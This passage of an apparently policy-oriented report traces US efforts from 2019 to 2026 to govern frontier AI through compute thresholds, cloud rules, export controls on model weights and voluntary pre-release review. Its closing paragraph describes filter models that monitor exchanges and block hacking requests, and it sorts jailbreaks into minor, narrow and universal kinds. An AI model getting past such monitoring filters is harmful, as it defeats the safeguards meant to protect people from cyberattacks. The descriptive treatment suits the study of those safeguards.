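- Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster was to report it.
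- Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations for both the developers and the foreign customers. Heim and Egan supported this number because it excluded existing models but would cover the next generation. Ansari gives the threshold for clusters as 10^20 operations a second, with fast connections between the machines. A cluster at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

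A count of operations measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. CSET thought a threshold based on this count was imperfect but probably the best available way to identify large models. It warned that developers had strong reasons to reduce the computing they needed, and that testers often cannot know a model's dangerous capabilities until after training. BIS might therefore find it simpler to treat all large models alike and decide based on the customer. That would have been a return to the usual approach of export control, in which officials mostly ask about the recipient and the use.

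Executive Order 14110 used the same trigger for cloud access and security review but imposed them under different legal authorities. The duties on developers were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industrial readiness, while those on cloud companies were based on emergency economic powers. Neither set of duties was an export licensing requirement, and a report filed under them could not by itself stop a company from training or releasing a model.

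Heim and Egan wanted to link cloud access more closely to security review. They proposed that the government use the red-teaming results to decide when to restrict access for more foreign customers. If American testers found that the newest American models posed serious military risks, BIS could extend its restrictions beyond the Entity List to a whole country. BIS did not adopt the proposal.

The cloud proposal of 29 January 2024 combined the orders of 2021 and 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that American providers would have had to identify all their customers, verify the foreign ones and make sure that foreign resellers ran similar programmes. They would also have had to report certain large AI training runs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the proposal would also have let Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud transactions with particular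 countries or persons. This was potentially a power to refuse access, but it was directed at malicious cyber activity and did not cover every customer barred from buying a chip.

The proposal BIS published came from its office for the security of information technology supply chains, which is separate from its licensing staff. BIS placed the proposal in a part of the federal regulations outside the EAR. A cloud company might therefore have dealt with one BIS office about its customers' identities and another about the chips in its data centres.

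ITIF, a Washington technology think-tank, accepted the aim of stopping foreign hackers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but called the proposed methods ineffective. It argued that they would make American providers less competitive and expose customers' personal information to new risks. Heim and Egan's defence, that providers already collect usage data for billing, answers only part of this objection, because a bill shows how many chips a customer used but not necessarily who owns or controls the customer.

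The government did not complete the scheme. In September 2024 BIS proposed detailed rules for the reports by developers and cluster owners. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before those rules were final. This removed the order that had called for the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the customer checks kept a legal basis.

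| Measure | What it called for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | A proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers | Still in force after January 2025, but with no final rule by then |
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Checks and reports above a computing threshold, and limits for companies on the Entity List | Commerce proposed similar checks and reports, but not the limits |
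| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports from developers, cluster owners and cloud companies | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed cloud rule, January 2024 | Identity checks, reports on AI training and a power to restrict some transactions | Not final by the end of 2024 |

Ansari argues that Executive Order 14110 at least showed that officials could administer reporting based on computing power. That is generous, because much of the system was still a proposal. Ansari also notes that the government had no independent technical way to check the figures companies reported.

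### Release and testing, 2019 to 2024

Companies meanwhile developed their own ways of deciding what to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news or to impersonate others, so it first published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

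OpenAI made these decisions itself and needed no official's approval for the delay or the eventual release. Its timetable also determined when each version became free of most export restrictions, because published software is generally outside the EAR. This was so even though the company had designed the timetable to prevent misuse by anyone, American or foreign.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model did not stop others from trying to reproduce it. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained to replicate it. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided for free. A company's decision to delay release has less effect if others can rent the computing power to build a similar model.

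OpenAI kept the weights of its next major model, GPT-3, on servers and began offering access through an API in 2020. This gave the company continuing control over how customers used the model, which it had lost with GPT-2 by publishing the weights. The reasoning in BIS's 2014 opinion seemed to apply because customers never downloaded the model, but lawyers later disputed how far that reasoning went.

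As models became more capable, the government sought a role in testing them. In July 2023, seven leading American companies agreed to voluntary safety and security standards, though Egan and Heim noted that nobody could enforce them. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under their central term, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government would get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

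The institute and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024, and published their findings four weeks later. Testing before release gave officials a chance to warn the company, and a company worried about its reputation or government contracts might well have listened. But the agreements gave the institute no power to delay a launch, and developers without an agreement did not have to share anything with it.

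### December 2024

By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department was involved in three of the four functions. One BIS office licensed chip exports, another was working on the cloud proposal, and the AI Safety Institute tested models. The department could in principle have shared information among them, but no rule made a test result grounds for refusing an export licence or a cloud account.

An American laboratory that finished a frontier model that December could offer it to the public without government consent. If it had an agreement with the institute, it was to give the testers access, but it did not have to wait for their approval. No export control applied specifically to the weights of advanced AI models, so private transfers of them were subject only to the general rules on destinations, military uses and listed companies. BIS tried to fill this gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion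 Rule. A Chinese competitor could not buy the best American chips without a licence that BIS would probably refuse, but it could still rent them from an American cloud company willing to serve it.

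## 2025: one rule for chips, cloud and model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first American regulation to control advanced chips, the data centres that house them and the weights of models trained on those chips together. All three controls were part of the EAR, so BIS would have run them all under export law. The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

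BIS warned in the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected the same models to bring large economic and social benefits if approved organisations ran them under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted the technology to spread, but under conditions set by the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the same day, called the rule one of the Biden administration's most ambitious economic and technological policies.

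### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on where the recipient was located and where its parent company was headquartered. The 2023 chip controls had also taken the parent company's headquarters into account.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists eighteen favoured partners of the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips without a licence once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. For China, Russia and other places under an American arms embargo, officials would refuse applications by default. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle group and faced a cap on its imports.

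The middle group included members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). American officials believed these governments had not yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those of the United States. The caps gave the governments a reason to adopt such controls, since BIS could double a country's cap in return for official assurances.

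### What the caps allowed

BIS measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The country cap of 790,000,000 TPP therefore equals about 50,000 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same estimate.

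The table converts the main allowances in the same way. Its last column shows how long the chips in each allowance would take to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlling a model, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Allowance | TPP | H100 chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
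| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| One country with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One approved national operator in one country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 9 days |

Small orders did not count against a country's cap, and officials expected this exception to cover the vast majority of chip orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*. A university or hospital could buy up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, but training a controlled model on that many chips would take years.

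The country cap was much less restrictive in this respect. A single cluster of a country's 50,000 chips could train a model past the threshold in about two months. The cap limited how much computing power a country could build up, but it did not by itself keep the country from training a controlled model. Weaker chips did not count toward the cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that a country could import any number of Nvidia's H20 chips, which fell below BIS's performance threshold.

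### Data centres and their customers

A company that wanted more chips could ask BIS for one of two kinds of approval as a "validated end user". A "universal" approval let a company from the United States or a favoured partner build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A "national" approval let a company from elsewhere build in one country, up to a limit that rose each quarter. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set this limit to keep national operators about twelve months behind the computing clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

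A company with universal approval still faced limits on where it could put its own machines. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 outside the United States and the favoured countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of these other countries. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for a requirement of this kind. Export officials had traditionally asked where a particular shipment was going, not how a company divided its computing power around the world.

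Approved operators also had to meet security standards. Their main server areas could have no windows, and they needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a response within fifteen minutes. Every six months they had to report their chips to BIS, and national operators had to include a list of their current customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would therefore have given some information about customers' identities to the officials who licensed the chips, while the unfinished cloud proposal of 2024 had left it to a different BIS office.

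The rule also barred approved operators from training a controlled model, without BIS's permission, for any company based outside the United States and the favoured countries. Companies that received chips under the exception for favoured countries had to promise not to rent them to such customers for that training. BIS warned all other cloud companies to ask these customers whether they meant to export the finished model, because a provider that helped with an unlicensed export might be breaking the law.

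BIS had not reversed its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is a service. Instead, it attached conditions to the chips and the resulting weights, which left much remote use unrestricted. BIS stated that approved operators could still offer API access and rent out machines for running models unless the government put equivalent limits on computers in the United States. A commercial laboratory in Shanghai could also rent chips to train a model below the threshold. Gibson Dunn and the Council on Foreign Relations both describe the rule as an attempt to close the cloud loophole, but it closed the loophole only for the largest training runs.

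### A control on model weights

The rule created a new category on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. An exception covered recipients based in the United States or a favoured country if they stored the weights securely and outside the embargoed countries. For other recipients, officials would refuse a licence by default.

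BIS mostly exempted deemed exports. A laboratory based in the United States or a favoured country needed no licence to let its permanent regular employees work with the weights, whatever their nationality. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that officials had generally made this exemption for emerging technologies because they worried about the effect on American business.

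BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad. Export law already covered some foreign goods made in factories that depend on American equipment. BIS extended this idea to data centres, treating the controlled chips as the factory and the weights as its product. Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models above the threshold would fall outside this authority, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. But it doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the claim or submit to it.

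Published weights were already outside the EAR, and BIS kept that exemption, so the rule did not cover open-weight models. BIS also saw no point in controlling a closed model if foreigners could download one just as good, so the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. For example, if the best open-weight model performed as well as closed models that took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence under 4E091.

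BIS included foreign models in this comparison, so a Chinese company that published a strong enough model would have loosened American export controls on closed ones. Public release could therefore change what needed a licence, but companies still decided whether to release their models, and they could offer closed models to the public through an API without asking BIS. BIS also did not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities. The AI Diffusion Rule partly merged export control with cloud access rules but left security review and public release separate.

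### The threshold after two years

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) questioned this approach the same month. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Caputo saw growing evidence that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it works on an answer. A count of training operations does not include this extra computation.

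OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released the next month, supported the point. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

The strongest evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that this figure includes the stages after pretraining. If BIS had enforced 4E091 with its original threshold, it would not have covered most of these models.

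Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results, helps explain why. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for three successive versions of its Sonnet model, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran the tests under different conditions.

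However, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's largest models had probably exceeded 10^26 operations. He used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic switched off in June 2026. If that guess is right, the threshold would have covered one of the models that worried officials most.

The threshold of 10^26 operations might soon have stopped covering some equally capable models. Nesov estimated that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. A developer using them could match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations using only 10^26, and any further gain would put an equally capable model below the threshold. BIS had instead prepared for the threshold becoming too low. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it over time, and the exemption for models no better than published ones would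 have raised it automatically, but BIS would have had to amend the rule to lower it.

This weakness matters more for some controls than for others. A cloud company has no model to test before its customer starts training, so a count of operations is one of the few triggers available. Somebody can test what a finished model does before a company sends its weights abroad, but BIS used the same number for both decisions. The caps on chips did not depend on the threshold, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But better methods weaken a cap too, because if each operation becomes three times as productive, 50,000 chips can do what 150,000 did before.

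### The argument at the time

Supporters thought the rule would make it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through other countries. BIS had found that these companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not import directly. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also stood to gain from limits on its Chinese rivals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company could meet the standards for universal approval.

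Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, predicted that the caps would give Chinese suppliers most of the world's markets. He expected Huawei to use state subsidies to win customers for its AI chips, as it had for its mobile networks a decade earlier. Others replied, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei was struggling to make high-performance chips in large numbers. Glueck also objected to the amount of reporting the rule required, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had consulted too little and acted during a presidential transition.

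Rhodium Group thought the rule's goals fitted the new administration's priorities but criticised its design, arguing that some of the caps and ratios defied market logic and might become obsolete. The rule also divided the European Union's single market, since only ten of the twenty-seven member states were on the favoured list. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* observed that controls once aimed at China and a few other countries now determined where buyers could put their chips and how they had to secure them.

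The division of the European market mattered because a cloud company planning one network for the whole Union would have faced different limits in Munich and Warsaw. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can say whether it would have reduced smuggling or helped Huawei, as some predicted.

### Announced in May 2025, removed in November 2026

In early May 2025 the administration signalled that it would repeal the rule but had reportedly not made a final decision, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). BIS announced the rescission on 13 May. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, reported that the administration would replace the rule with something "much simpler" and was interested in AI deals with individual governments.

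It was premature to call the rule "revoked". According to an updated note by another firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formalise the rescission later in the Federal Register, where agencies publish changes to their regulations. The Federal Register's record of the rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), gives its effective date as 13 January 2025 and links to an entry in the government's 2025 regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". An agenda entry announces a plan but does not change a regulation.

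BIS carried out the plan eighteen months after announcing it in May 2025. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, "formally rescinds" the regulations, which BIS said it had never enforced, and creates new controls on remote computing. The rule amends the part of the export regulations that contains the Commerce Control List, where BIS had placed 4E091.

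Category 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, though the government was not enforcing it. McGuire said on 16 June that the Biden administration had regulated the export of models and that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. A company that exported controlled weights without a licence that month would have broken the regulation as written, with only BIS's announcement to rely on. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models that June already had a published export control on model weights, but it exempted most foreign employees and did not restrict API access. They used a private is-informed letter instead.

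## April to early June 2026: government review before release

At the start of April 2026, American companies still decided for themselves when to release a model, and government testers saw new models only by agreement with the companies. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI developers. It began to reconsider when Anthropic announced a model that the company thought too dangerous to sell to the public.

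### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

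Defenders can use this skill to repair software, and attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale and set up Project Glasswing to let chosen organisations search their own systems for flaws. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon's cloud business also offered the model, but only within the same project (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Anthropic's release decision so also determined who could use the model through the cloud, though no law required this.

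Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thought the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

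Officials worried about Mythos Preview in April and May. Some accounts confuse it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the export order of 12 June.

They could not rely on Anthropic's restraint for long. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In February the British institute had estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both models had substantially exceeded that trend.

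### Officials ask for a say

The administration was on bad terms with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose and wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still went to the White House on 17 April, while officials wanted wider government access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

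At the end of April officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give about seventy more organisations access to the model, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. They objected partly because of the danger, and reportedly also because they feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. On 2 June Anthropic exceeded that plan by extending access to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions "several weeks of close collaboration" with the US government, among others, but does not state whether officials had dropped their objection. The episode suggests de facto licensing, since Anthropic expanded access after talks with officials who had no legal role in the decision, but it does not prove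 that Anthropic needed their consent.

Meanwhile the White House was considering a formal process. Officials wanted to avoid blame for a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack and to know whether new models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released*. Some favoured a system in which the government would see models first but could not block their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, however, said in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) that companies should release models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so his comparison implied that companies would need a licence to release a model.

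That prospect alarmed people who had welcomed the administration's hands-off approach. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argued that any official who stands between a company and its revenue can demand concessions, and that later administrations might demand different ones. He preferred the voluntary testing that CAISI already did.

### The draft that Trump dropped

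The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

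Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Critics thought the review period was too long, questioned the Treasury's role in the review, and feared that companies might be unable to share models with allied countries that run their own safety tests (PPC Land, 2026). But days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than sixty other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory.

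Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House announced that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as Fortune (2026) reported. The draft had leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full, so anyone can compare the two texts. They differ in two notable ways:

- The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR.
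- The draft had officials consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The signed order has them consult the secretary of commerce, through that director.

The draft's 90-day review was voluntary, like the review in the final order, and the draft disclaimed licensing in the same words. The Next Web wrongly described the draft's review as "mandatory testing". The signed version is weaker mainly because its review is shorter. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the argument, since "practically the same document was signed anyway".

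### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, contains the review process. It gave officials sixty days, until 1 August, to create a test for AI models and a framework for working with the companies that make them.

Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but lawyers generally take it to include judging individual models. For instance, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concludes that the NSA has the final say over which models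 qualify.

*New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing what a model can do may replace the government's earlier reliance on computing power. Such a test avoids the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold, which could miss a capable model trained efficiently. But the new test is narrow, and would not cover a model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. It is also secret, so developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

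Under the voluntary framework, clause (b) lets a company ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The company can also work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, the first to get the model. The Congressional Research Service reads the clause in the same way. The public may have to wait much longer than a month. News reports often misdescribed the 30 days. Fortune, for example, carried an account of a review lasting "up to a month before their public release".

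The joint choice of partners is a bigger change than the review. Anthropic had picked the first Glasswing members itself, and officials had no formal role when they objected to later ones. Under the framework, officials help choose partners from the start. The order gives no criteria for the choice and no way to settle a disagreement. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but warned that this gives officials a means of picking winners, and that organisations left out may be less prepared for new attacks. The framework combines security review with part of the release decision, because the same agencies examine a model and help decide who gets it first.

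### A timeline for one model

Suppose a company in Seattle finishes a model called Heron at the end of August 2026 and takes part in every part of the framework that is open to it. The dates below are invented. The order controls few of them, as the last column shows.

| Date | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company asks whether Heron is covered | Nothing obliges it to ask |
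| 15 September | The NSA finds that it is, and government access begins | No deadline for the finding |
| 15 October | Trusted partners get Heron | Government access before this date lasts up to 30 days |
| 26 November | The company releases Heron to the public | No minimum or maximum for the partner stage |

The public gets Heron 72 days after the government does. Under the abandoned draft, a full 90-day review would have moved the partners' date to 14 December and, with a partner stage of the same length, the public release to 25 January. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at a law firm, warns business customers about this longer wait. The partner stage can also continue indefinitely. Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was adding partners and still had no safeguards it considered strong enough for a general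 release.

The company could leave the process at any point. If it told officials on 1 October that it would not wait any longer, the order would give them no power to stop it.

The shorter window also means the government has fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had been covered and evenly spaced, the government would have been reviewing about six models at a time under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window.

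### Which agency does what

| Agency | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps lead the work on the test and framework; forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws |
| NSA, part of the Defense Department | Helps lead the same work; its director makes the determination |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Helps lead the same work; issues binding directives to protect civilian federal systems |
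| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the test, the framework and the determination |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the test and the framework |
| Justice | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

CISA must also help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Finding a model dangerous can therefore lead to wider access as well as delay.

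The Treasury is an odd choice to lead on software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that it may have got the role because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a large part in AI policy after Mythos. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse.

Commerce's small role is more surprising. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that it could see what the models could do. Four weeks later, Trump's order gave the leading roles to other agencies. It does not mention CAISI,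 and it does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce before making a determination.

The order also does not mention BIS, so it leaves export control and security review formally separate, with the NSA judging the models and BIS licensing exports. The revision to the draft did bring the commerce secretary, who oversees both BIS and NIST, into the consultations, but only through NIST's director.

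### What the two disclaimers permit

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Officials therefore may not rely on section 3 as authority for a licence, but the clause does not stop them from relying on another law. Lennett (2026) goes too far in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* by reading it as a ban on any licensing system. The White House summary in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound broader than it is.

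Section 5(a) preserves any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Presidents routinely include such a clause, but this one matters because BIS already had broad licensing powers under ECRA, including the power to send is-informed letters.

Suppose the NSA's testers find that Heron can break into the networks of well-defended banks. Nothing in section 3 would let officials forbid the company to release it. BIS could still require a licence for any part of the release that counts as an export, if its own statute and regulations allowed that. Whether BIS could use the testers' findings would depend on the terms of access, because the order calls for limits on "use" and disclosure but leaves officials and companies to work them out. The company could not go to court to enforce section 3(c), since under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights. The same model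 could therefore go through a voluntary review and still need an export licence. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used its export powers against Anthropic.

Officials can also pressure companies without requiring a licence. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Hayes and colleagues expect the consequences to be commercial and reputational, partly because the government is a large customer. Critics disagreed about whether the order did too much or too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, called its voluntary nature a "fiction".

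Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an order the government would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that varied by case. The White House's objection to Anthropic's April plan supports their argument, since officials made it before any framework existed. But the signed order does not rule out similar objections in the future.

### Memorandum 11

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed a directive on how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum names no company, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had been over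 whether a supplier could limit military use.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that national security staff could get the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers. Over the same period, they were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect models from theft. These partnerships could include sharing intelligence, testing models together and helping to vet staff.

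The memorandum does not mention review before release, so a company that declined the June framework would not automatically put its contracts at risk. However, the NSA's director has duties under both documents. The director determines which models are covered, helps set up the security partnerships with AI companies, and helps draw up standard tests for the AI systems that national security agencies use.

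## June 2026: an export order stops a public AI service

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either form, and the company switched both off for everyone. According to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

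Fable's safety depended partly on filters, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Because filters make mistakes, Anthropic set these to block a wide margin of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. A "jailbreak" is a way of getting past such safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets into this margin, narrow and harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous ability, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

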